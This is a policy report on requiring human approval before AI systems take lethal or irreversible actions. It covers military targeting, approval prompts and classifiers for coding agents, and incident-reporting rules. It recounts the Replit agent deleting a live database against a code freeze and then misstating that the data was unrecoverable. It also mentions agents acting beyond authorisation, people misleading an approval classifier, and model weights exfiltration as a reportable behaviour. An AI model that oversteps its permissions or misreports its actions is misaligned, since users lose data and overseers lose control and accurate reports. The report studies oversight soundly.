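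Cadets receive training in both AI and military decisions, which may explain why wrong advice misled them less often than it misled the public. But they also scored higher in the practice rounds, with 77% correct compared with 52% for the public, and took the test three years later. The difference in how often they were misled remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but the researchers say they can't prove the training caused it.

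#### What this says about officers

These experiments are good evidence that automation bias can affect decisions about targets, but weak evidence about how often a trained officer would miss a mistake. Holbrook and his co-authors say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and call for studies of people with relevant expertise. An officer may know the area, have other intelligence and be able to ask for another look. Officers also know that a mistake could kill someone, whereas the cadets risked nothing and earned a small course bonus for completing the survey.

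Other differences make the officer's job harder. The participants made only ten or twelve decisions, so they had no time to become bored or to develop the trust in the machine that builds over months. They also had to give their own answer before seeing the machine's. An officer who reviews a drone's proposal usually sees its answer first and may never form an independent opinion.

People may also resist some kinds of advice more than others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. Self-reports are a poor way to detect a bias people may not notice in themselves. Still, an officer might reject a machine's advice on how much civilian harm is acceptable to destroy a radar, but accept without question that the object is a radar.

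### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

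According to the board's public summary, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but it identifies several weaknesses. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing also described the identification problem as already known and recommended that crews operate the system manually.

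The number of friendly aircraft made the problem harder. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If software mistakes 1 in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile, it will produce about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms will be false. The two shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties but, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot engagements. A reviewer who sees only the alarms needs to know the share of engagements. The 1% in the earlier example looks optimistic for a weapon whose targets are rare.

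In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, blames the shootdowns largely on the Army's reliance on automatic mode without adequate preparation. He had warned about this more than ten years earlier. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

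Both cases are therefore stronger evidence against human supervision than against per-action authorisation. The board recommended more operator control. But the loss of the F-18 shows how an added human step can fail.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby to give people a second look before any missile was fired. The system then reported a ballistic missile that wasn't there, probably because of radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed the F-18. The officer's order had effectively authorised firing, but he either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

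An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. A longer delay might have given someone time to notice the false track, but a separate command that can only mean "fire at this target" would be a simpler improvement.

### The dispute over Lavender

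Lavender is a program the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person the program marked as a target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

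Kahn and her co-authors also think the reports that reviews lasted only seconds are probably wrong, citing later reporting in the Washington Post. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to how much confidence its commanders required before a strike, rather than to hurried reviewers.

The public accounts don't settle which version is right, so it is unclear how much longer reviews would have helped. If officers checked little beyond a target's sex, they would have caught the program's mistake when it named a woman, but almost never when it named the wrong man. A longer and more thorough review could have caught more errors. If commanders accepted weak evidence, even careful officers would have approved many wrong targets by following the rules, and extra time would have changed little.

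### Is five seconds enough?

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. The rule would not cover defensive systems that cannot wait, and operational commanders could waive it if they notified Congress.

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand the traffic around an automated car. Deciding whether to kill someone is harder than noticing where other cars are, because the officer has to compare the target with his intelligence reports, look for civilians, and consider whether the strike is worth the risk to them.

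The proposal is also hard to reconcile with ARI's own account of the Patriot shootdowns. ARI says that the Patriot operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, and that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less. Five seconds would not solve that problem, and the exception for defensive systems would probably have covered Patriot anyway. ARI accepts that time alone doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight, and presents five seconds as the lower end of what might work.

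Holbrook's results suggest that more time alone may do little. Participants could view the final image for as long as they wanted, yet they still gave way in most disagreements. They had no new information, so extra time could only help them remember what they had already seen.

Five seconds could be enough to confirm a decision that someone has already mostly made. An officer who has watched a truck for an hour can quickly check that it is still the same truck and that nobody has walked up to it. If he has never seen the target, he might spend all five seconds finding it on the map. In the valley, he would have to examine the image of the radar and remember what the reports said about the village beside it, which would probably take at least a minute.

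A legal minimum can also become the normal pace. If the minimum is five seconds, one officer could approve 720 targets an hour without breaking the rule. In a June letter to Congress, ARI (2026) and two other groups asked for "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", without giving a number. That describes the aim better but is much harder to enforce. A limit on approvals per officer might be a useful compromise. Twenty an hour would leave an average of three minutes for each, and the officer could spend longer on the difficult ones.

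### Other ways to catch more mistakes

**Independent information** lets the officer check the drone's proposal against data the drone didn't use. A camera image from another aircraft, for example, can reveal an error in the signature list. Holbrook and his co-authors also suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only when they ask. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals, but say such measures have yet to be tested in decisions about killing. Having the machine explain its advice is a less reliable safeguard. Kahn and her co-authors cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

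Training can help, but its content matters. The cadets' results are encouraging, but the nine-country survey suggests that a brief introduction to AI could be worse than a thorough course, because people with a little background followed the advice most readily. Patriot crews had been trained to trust the software. A better course would show operators the machine's actual mistakes and let them practise refusing approval.

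**A second approver** helps only if the two people can disagree. If each independently catches 90% of mistakes, together they miss 1% of them, and the original 1% error rate falls to 0.01%. But if the second officer sees the same screen and knows that a colleague has already approved, he may catch almost nothing that the first one missed. Requiring both to approve also blocks more correct strike proposals. If each independently refuses 5% of them, the pair refuses nearly 10%. The targeting experiments above tested people one at a time, so they don't show how much a second person would add. The two-person rule for access to nuclear weapons is mainly a defence against misuse, rather than against two honest officers believing the same false report.

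**Testing whether operators refuse** would directly measure how often they catch wrong proposals. Testers could mix deliberately wrong proposals into realistic exercises and count how many the operators approve. Airports do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Senator Kelly's bill would require checks that operators can still identify targets without the machine, but an operator with that skill may still defer to the machine when it is running.

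Testing officers with planted mistakes takes far fewer trials than testing the weapon. If a unit catches all 30 planted mistakes, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of mistakes of that kind. Testers would also have to count refusals of correct proposals, because otherwise officers could pass by refusing everything.

Choosing the mistakes is hard. If they are too obvious, the unit will do better in the exercise than in war. Officers may also look more carefully when they know they are in a test. Armies could reuse mistakes from real operations, such as the false missile track that led to the loss of the F-18, and show these to crews during a long, uneventful shift without telling them which day.

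## How is the requirement applied to software agents?

Developers rarely require a person to approve every irreversible action by a software agent. Coding agents, the most common kind, usually needed the user's approval for each command that could do damage. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a second AI model give most of those approvals, so the safeguard now relies on a measured error rate rather than on a person deciding each time. Users had been approving almost everything, and in Anthropic's tests the model caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

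### Where an approval step can go

A language model can't send an email or delete a file by itself. It writes a request, called a tool call, naming a function and its parameters, such as a refund of $30 on order 4417. An ordinary program around the model then carries out the request and returns the result. That program can hold each request until a person or an automated process has checked it. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, points out that such a check still works after an attacker has tricked the model, because the model can only request a transfer and the program can block it.

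Suppose a shop has sold a faulty kettle, and its owner tells an agent to handle the recall. The agent can look up the buyers, refund them, email them, post a notice on the website and delete old records. The owner could approve the whole plan at the start, or each action as it comes up. A refund needs approval before the bank receives the instruction, an email before it is sent, and a notice before it goes live. Approval for deletion can come later, because the agent can move the records to a recycle bin and ask only before emptying it.

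Under per-action authorisation, the owner approves each call the agent makes. A setting that always allows refunds under $50 is standing authorisation, and watching the agent, ready to stop it, is human supervision. Liu (2026), in *LERA*, distinguishes "default-execute" from "default-block" and argues that systems capable of irreversible effects should block until someone has made a judgment.

An approval can also become outdated while an action waits. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is still in a queue when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. Shajari proposes that the program check the approval again just before the order takes effect, and reject the order if the approval is out of date. The same problem would arise if the shop's owner approved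 the recall email at nine and the manufacturer announced at ten that the kettles were safe. Shajari has tested the idea only in simulated trading.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

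The freeze existed only as text in the model's instructions. The agent had access to the live database, and no program between the two checked whether Lemkin had approved the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company then began to separate the databases that agents work on from live ones, so that an agent couldn't delete live data even if it disregarded an instruction.

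The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. The deletion was therefore unauthorised but reversible, and the agent was wrong about whether it could be undone. A developer who lets the agent decide which actions are serious enough to need approval is relying on the same unreliable judgement.

### What developers now ask for

An early statement of the requirement appears in OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agentic systems, by Shavit and colleagues. They suggested that some decisions, such as a large irreversible payment, may be too important to delegate, and that the user should approve them first. They also warned that people who must approve many actions quickly can't consider each one properly.

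Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long followed a broad version of this rule. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), it could only read files by default and needed the user's approval to edit them or run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode by default from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier, a second model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

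Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. It also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. It needs approval mainly to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, users can have a separate reviewer agent handle these approval requests without changing the sandbox's limits.

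Developers also train their models to ask for confirmation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, advises special caution before potentially destructive actions, since that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to request approval or confirmation 11% of the time. This habit is useful, but it has the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze, because the action goes ahead whenever the model fails to ask.

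### Which actions are irreversible?

The effect of a command can depend on the folder it runs in. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clear out the files left over from building a program and then rebuild it. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". What this deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the leftovers, while in another it removes the program's source code and its entire history. A reviewer, whether a person or a model, can't tell from the command alone which will happen.

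Wu and colleagues' system runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there, and gives a short report of the effects to a separate model, which compares them with what the user asked for. The system keeps the changes if that model approves and restores the snapshot if it doesn't. On 682 tasks designed to lead agents to cause harm, 6.7% ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for the six existing systems tested. On a second set, where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. The system blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of those tasks. The gap is large, but the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because Wu and colleagues built the second set themselves and ran each task only once.

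The method works for deletions because a snapshot can undo them, but a snapshot cannot reverse a payment or an email that has left the sandbox. The system therefore cuts off the network during the trial run and reports what the command tried to send. That helps the reviewer, but someone still has to decide whether to allow the real payment or email without first seeing its consequences.

Effects on other people are harder to assess. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague, and the user may have had no authority over it. Clicking "approve" would then not have met the condition that the right person gives approval. An action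 can also be reversible for one party only. The shop can take down its notice about the kettle, but the manufacturer can't make customers forget it.

Small steps can also add up to an irreversible action that nobody approved. Suppose an agent deletes a backup to save space, which is safe while the original exists. An hour later it deletes the original, assuming that a backup exists. Each step looks reversible on its own, but together they destroy the data.

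### The irreversibility budget

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a way to limit such steps. The paper is about military agents, but the method would work for any agent that uses tools. Each action $a$ gets a score $\iota(a)$ from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for something that nobody can undo. The score takes account of how many people or things the action affects and how quickly someone would have to reverse it. The program adds up the scores as the agent works:

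$$I_C(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j).$$

When the total reaches a budget $I_B$ that a person has set, the agent must stop and ask for a new authorisation.

The table applies this to the kettle recall with a budget of 1, using invented scores. The last column shows a fixed rule check, which compares each call with a written policy. The policy allows refunds of up to $50 each and $2,000 a day, changes to the shop's listings, and emails to its customers, but no deletions.

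| Action | Score | Running total | Fixed rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the buyers | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Take the kettle off sale | 0.1 | 0.1 | Allow |
| Refund 40 buyers $30 each | 0.4 (0.01 each) | 0.5 | Allow |
| Email the buyers to throw the kettle away | 0.9 | 1.4 | Allow |
| Delete the kettle's sales records | 0.6 | 2.0 | Deny |

The email takes the total past 1, so the agent has to stop. But Sahoo's formula counts actions the agent has already executed, so on a literal reading the agent sends the email first and asks before deleting the records. By then the owner can no longer decide whether to send the email, the action that mattered most. The program should add the next action's score to the total before allowing that action, which would stop the agent at 0.5, before it sends the email. Sahoo's framework comes close to this, because it also requires agents to show the operator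 their planned actions and how much of the allowed irreversibility each plan would use up.

A large budget can allow very serious actions. In Sahoo's example mission, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each, with a shared cap of 25. On the same scale, sending an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1, so an armed drone with a budget of 5 could send five before it had to stop and ask. A budget should probably come with a rule that any action scoring above, say, 0.8 needs its own approval.

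Adding the scores also assumes that each score stays the same whatever else the agent has done. If deleting the backup and deleting the original each score 0.2, the total is only 0.4 even though the data is gone. The program would have to raise the score for deleting the original to nearly 1 once the backup is gone, which requires information about the backup.

#### Comparing budgets with fixed rules

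A fixed rule check is simpler and more predictable. Uchibeke's version gives every agent a signed list of what it may do, and the same request always gets the same answer. If the check breaks down, the program refuses the call. The daily limit on refunds is a small budget, though it counts only money. But the rules treat an email telling 40 people to throw away their property as no more serious than one confirming a delivery date. Uchibeke accepts that the check can't prevent unintended side effects from actions the policy allows.

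The fixed check is much better supported. Uchibeke reports that it took a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 runs. In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers talked the model into breaking the rules 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while none of 879 attempts succeeded under a strict one. If future attackers behave like these, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.34%. But the result means little without knowing how much legitimate work the strict policy blocked. Uchibeke's company develops the system, and the part that would refer a doubtful call to a person exists only in the specification.

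Sahoo's evidence for the budget is a single invented scenario, in which the budget never runs out. Sahoo acknowledges that the paper's measures still need calibration. Nobody yet knows whether a budget of 1 or 5 would stop an agent at the right moments.

### What people do with approval prompts

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its business customers' software, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

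These figures suggest that requiring human approval only for irreversible calls would be practical. People would see one prompt for every 125 calls, or four a day for an agent that makes 500 calls a day. But Claude labelled the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Claude also judged each call separately and would have missed harm that builds up over several steps. The averages also don't show whether a person was involved in the irreversible calls. About 8,000 calls in the sample were irreversible and about 270,000 had no human in the loop, so in principle every irreversible call could have been unsupervised.

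Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on complex ones. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene.

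That argument is convincing for edits to code, which a user can inspect and reverse, but much weaker for irreversible actions. A user who notices a bad payment after ten minutes can't undo it if the money has gone. For the 0.8%, a right to interrupt can't replace approval in advance unless the program builds in a delay.

People approve nearly all the prompts they get. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts and later put the figure at 97%. A careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were fine, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at its individual steps.

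Anthropic ran a better test by planting an error. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Prompt fatigue could explain the decline, but not why about five in six testers approved the command even when they were fresh. Because they were hired for a coding study, they had less reason to care than someone whose own files were at risk. The result therefore probably understates how carefully people protect their own work, but the prompts may still not be a reliable barrier.

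Users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks disabled. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. These settings are standing authorisations, about as broad as a commander's open-ended approval to strike any hostile target anywhere.

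### Replacing prompts with classifiers

Developers have a commercial reason to remove approval prompts. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and an agent can't work overnight if it has to wait for a person to approve its actions. There is also a safety argument. If users respond to constant prompts by switching off all the checks, an imperfect automatic check could leave them safer.

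The classifiers at both companies work in broadly the same way. Each is a separate model that compares a proposed action with the user's request and a policy on harmful actions. If the classifier blocks the action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can look for a safer method. Repeated blocks stop the agent or return the decision to the user. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval under the old arrangement. The classifier approved 713 of them and blocked 7. The agent found another method for four of the blocked actions and asked the user about the other three.

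Both companies publish error rates. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of the same kind. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the reviewer into giving approval, and that it does not guarantee security.

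Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about authorisation. The classifier usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier had to infer what the user meant, which the user would have known.

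In the study with planted commands, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had let through, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is less conclusive. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

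The miss rate also depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a miss rate of 81% from a test of 128 ambiguous tasks. That account is second-hand, but one would expect a classifier to do worst on ambiguous requests, because the user hasn't clearly said what he authorises.

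A classifier can make unauthorised actions rare, but a per-action rule allows none. If 10 of every 10,000 actions exceed what users asked for and the classifier catches 90% of them, one unauthorised action gets through per 10,000. A service whose agents take 10 million actions a day would then have 1,000 unauthorised actions a day. Tired users might well approve more than that if asked about each action. But the users affected authorised only the task, and choosing auto mode doesn't mean consenting to whatever the classifier misses.

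Human attention is probably most useful before the work starts, when users do reject plans, and just before the few actions that nobody can undo. In the kettle recall, the owner could approve the plan and the email while a classifier handled the rest. The prompt for the email would have to show the message and its recipients, because even fresh testers approved most dangerous commands when they had only the prompt's text to judge from.

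## What do existing rules count as an incident?

Most rules count an event as an incident if it caused harm, broke the law or exposed a fault. Very few depend on whether a person had approved the action. An unauthorised action that hurts nobody can therefore go unreported, even if it shows that nobody was in control of the machine. The clearest exception is the rules for American nuclear weapons, which give an unauthorised launch its own reporting code. Two proposals in Congress would add something similar for military AI.

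### Conventional weapons

Directive 3000.09 defines two kinds of event that might seem to call for a report. One is an unintended engagement, which depends on whom or what the operators meant to hit. The other is a failure, in which a system has lost or appears to have lost some intended function, or cannot perform as designed. The directive lists many possible causes of failure, including human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield.

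In the earlier example, a faulty clock let a drone destroy a genuine enemy radar at 16:10, ten minutes after its approval ran out. This was a failure, because the drone should have stopped. It was probably not an unintended engagement, because the commander wanted the valley's radars destroyed. The strike would have been just as unauthorised if the clock had worked but a lieutenant with no authority to extend the mission had typed in a later finishing time. In that case, the drone would have done exactly what its designers intended.

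The directive uses the two terms to specify what designers and testers should minimise. It doesn't require anyone to report either kind of event.

The duty to report comes from Directive 2311.01, which sets up the Pentagon's law of war programme. A "reportable incident" is one that a commander or other responsible official determines, from credible information, may involve a war crime or another violation of the law of war. The official only has to conclude that the information merits a further look, not that a violation happened. The unit's commander must then report the incident immediately up the chain of command. The duty covers suspected violations by anyone, including allies and the enemy.

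This sets a low standard of evidence, but the evidence has to concern a breach of the law of war. The late strike exceeded the officer's approval, but it hit a lawful target with nobody else nearby, so it probably wouldn't qualify. The authorised strike on the television van might qualify if there were credible information that the officer had skipped an easy check.

A missing approval can still make a strike reportable indirectly, by making it unlawful. If Sari is right that the law sometimes requires a person to verify a target, a unit may break the law by letting a drone strike without review when it has a working link to the drone and an officer free to check the target. Its commander would then have to report the strike. A commander who reads the law differently could decide there was nothing to report.

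She could also investigate the late strike as a breach of orders or an equipment fault. But neither directive would require her to, and people outside her command might never hear about it.

### Nuclear weapons

American forces report nuclear weapon events under code names defined in joint and service manuals. The recipient can tell from the name roughly what has happened and how urgent it is.

| Code name | Event |
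|---|---|
| Nucflash | A possible launch, detonation or similar event that is accidental, unauthorised or unexplained, and could create a risk of nuclear war |
| Broken Arrow | An accident involving a nuclear weapon, such as a fire or the release of radioactive material, that creates no risk of war |
| Empty Quiver | The theft, seizure or loss of a nuclear weapon |
| Bent Spear | A significant incident short of an accident, such as serious damage to a weapon |
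| Dull Sword | A safety deficiency or lesser fault |

Nucflash, Broken Arrow and Empty Quiver reports go to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Nucflash has the highest priority, and crews have minutes to make the first report by voice. Dull Sword reports can go through ordinary safety channels.

An event can count as a Nucflash even if nobody is hurt. A possible or unexplained launch is enough, so a crew shouldn't wait to find out whether it was unauthorised before reporting it. If a missile took off without an order and fell harmlessly into the sea, the nuclear codes would make it the most urgent report a crew could send, while a harm-based rule might treat it as a minor event.

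A Nucflash report requires both a lack of authorisation and a risk of nuclear war, so a technician who opened a panel without permission would not cause one.

This combination is easier to apply to nuclear missiles than to drones. A missile launch needs an order from the president, and crews know whether they have received one. To recognise the drone's strike on the radar at 16:10 as unauthorised, someone has to know that the approval ended at 16:00, that it covered only this valley, and that no one with authority had extended it. If those limits were only discussed aloud before the drone was launched, the breach may go unnoticed.

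### What the 2026 bills would add

The broadest proposal is Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In the committee's May text, an AI system causes a "covered AI incident" if it does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
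- "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails"
- materially degrades the performance or reliability of a mission, in real use or a realistic test
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

The second item doesn't mention harm. If the four o'clock limit is an approved mission guardrail, the drone's late strike is an incident even though it destroyed the right target. An unapproved strike would also be an incident if the drone was required to get approval for each strike.

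The bill doesn't define "guardrails", though, so what counts as an incident depends partly on how the Pentagon would read the word. A limit built into the software is clearly a guardrail, but a commander's spoken instruction to check with her first may not be. The definition also covers only what the AI system does. When the lieutenant without authority types in a later finishing time, he exceeds his approval but the drone stays within the limits it was given, so officials could reasonably argue that no AI incident had occurred.

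The last item covers near misses. If the drone begins a dive towards a television van and the supervising officer aborts it, that is clearly a near miss. The bill's wording could also cover a case under per-action authorisation in which the drone proposes the van as a target and the officer refuses, since a less careful officer might have approved. If 1% of 10,000 proposals are wrong, the programme could receive 100 reports of an approval step working as intended. Those reports would help measure how often officers catch mistakes, but they could obscure the two or three cases in which the drone acted without requesting approval.

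Vulnerabilities are also reportable, including weaknesses that could lead to "unauthorized or unintended behavior". A mechanic who found the faulty clock before the mission could therefore report it as a vulnerability.

Reports would go "promptly" to an official whom the Secretary of Defense designates. The bill sets no number of hours or days and doesn't say who in a unit must report. The official would sort incidents by whether they need a response across the department, within one programme or locally. For incidents that need a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued using the system. That requirement could give officials a reason to put incidents in a lower group.

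The bill asks for non-punitive reporting, so that soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without retaliation "on the basis of that report alone". This would leave a contractor who reported a software fault fairly safe, but the department could still punish an officer who reported that she had approved a strike beyond her authority, because the strike itself was an offence separate from the report. Unauthorised actions by people may therefore be the hardest kind of incident to learn about through voluntary reports.

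Congress would get an annual report from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents and how officials had categorised them. Those categories describe the size of the response, not the cause. Unless the Pentagon chose to give a breakdown by cause, Congress could not tell whether a total of 40 incidents included 30 strikes outside approved limits or none.

The programme was still in the defence bill the House passed in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

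#### The Senate repositories

The Senate committee's draft would create an incident repository, which the Arms Control Association describes as a place to track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The faulty clock would count as both a system failure and unintended behaviour. But a weapon that worked correctly after someone without authority activated it would fit none of the three categories, unless the final definitions were broader.

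The HALO Act would put a similar repository under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It would hold "operational incidents, weapon system failures, and unintended weapon system behaviors", but the bill defines none of these terms. "Operational incidents" could include every unauthorised strike if the Director defined it that way. The bill doesn't specify who must submit reports or set a deadline for them.

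It does define an unintended engagement, as force that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend" as targets, including excessive collateral damage. This leaves out deliberate disobedience, because an operator who strikes a building his commander has ruled out still hits his intended target. The definition takes account of the intentions of the general whom the bill makes responsible only in its reference to collateral damage.

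The HALO Act would also require a report to Congress every six months, with a detailed account of "critical incidents". The examples are all harms or legal violations: civilian casualties, damage to civilian property or protected infrastructure, and other unintended effects that are inconsistent with the law of armed conflict. The report would also assess how effective human oversight had been in significant operations. The Pentagon could mention an unauthorised but harmless strike in that assessment, but the Act would not clearly require it to.

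The HALO Act exempts some weapons from its rules on human authority, such as missile defences that can't wait for a person's approval and are unlikely to kill anyone. The exemption covers the sections on design, review and prohibited uses, but not the section that creates the incident repository. If such a weapon fired at the wrong object, the event would apparently still belong in the repository. That seems sensible, since incident reports matter most for weapons that fire without human approval.

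#### "Unauthorized autonomous action"

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) comes closest to naming lack of authorisation as a reason to report. It would require companies that supply frontier AI models to the Pentagon to report any "materially concerning model behavior". The bill's examples include deception, evading safeguards, and "unauthorized autonomous action".

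The phrase has no definition. An AI agent that sent a message without a required approval would seem to have taken such an action. But the behaviour must also be materially concerning, and the list ends with "other behavior that poses a significant risk" to national security or to the Pentagon's operations, people or systems. A company's lawyer could argue from those words that everything on the list must pose a significant risk, so the unapproved message would count only if it could have done real damage.

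Another condition, which may matter more, is that a company has to report the behaviour only if it was "not previously disclosed to the Department". Suppose a supplier warns the Pentagon in January that its agent sometimes runs commands without waiting for approval, and in March the agent does this during a live operation. The supplier could say that it had already disclosed the behaviour. The Pentagon would then know that the model can act without approval, but might not know how often it does.

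The supplier would have seven days from discovering the behaviour to report it to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The deadline would be 72 hours for other matters, such as theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The 72-hour deadline would also cover one kind of unauthorised action by a model, trying to copy out its own weights. The Pentagon would have to tell the armed services committees within seven days of receiving a report or discovering an incident itself, so Congress could learn of an unauthorised autonomous action up to 14 days after the supplier did.

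The bill requires a supplier to report how someone compromised, manipulated or misused the system, whether anyone reached the weights or training data, and what the effects might be. The supplier does not have to report what the model had permission to do or who should have approved its actions. The Secretary could add that requirement, because the bill lets him require other information.

The duty to report would apply only to companies that supply the Pentagon with a frontier model, meaning one that the Secretary designates as important to national security because of its scale, capability, use or potential for misuse. Such a company would have to report incidents involving any AI system it developed or provided, not just the frontier model. The bill would therefore cover the small program that recognises radar signals in the drone if such a company made it, but a specialist firm with no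 frontier model would have no duty to report, even though its program determines when the drone strikes.

### Civil rules

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed reporting system for civilian AI. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
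- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

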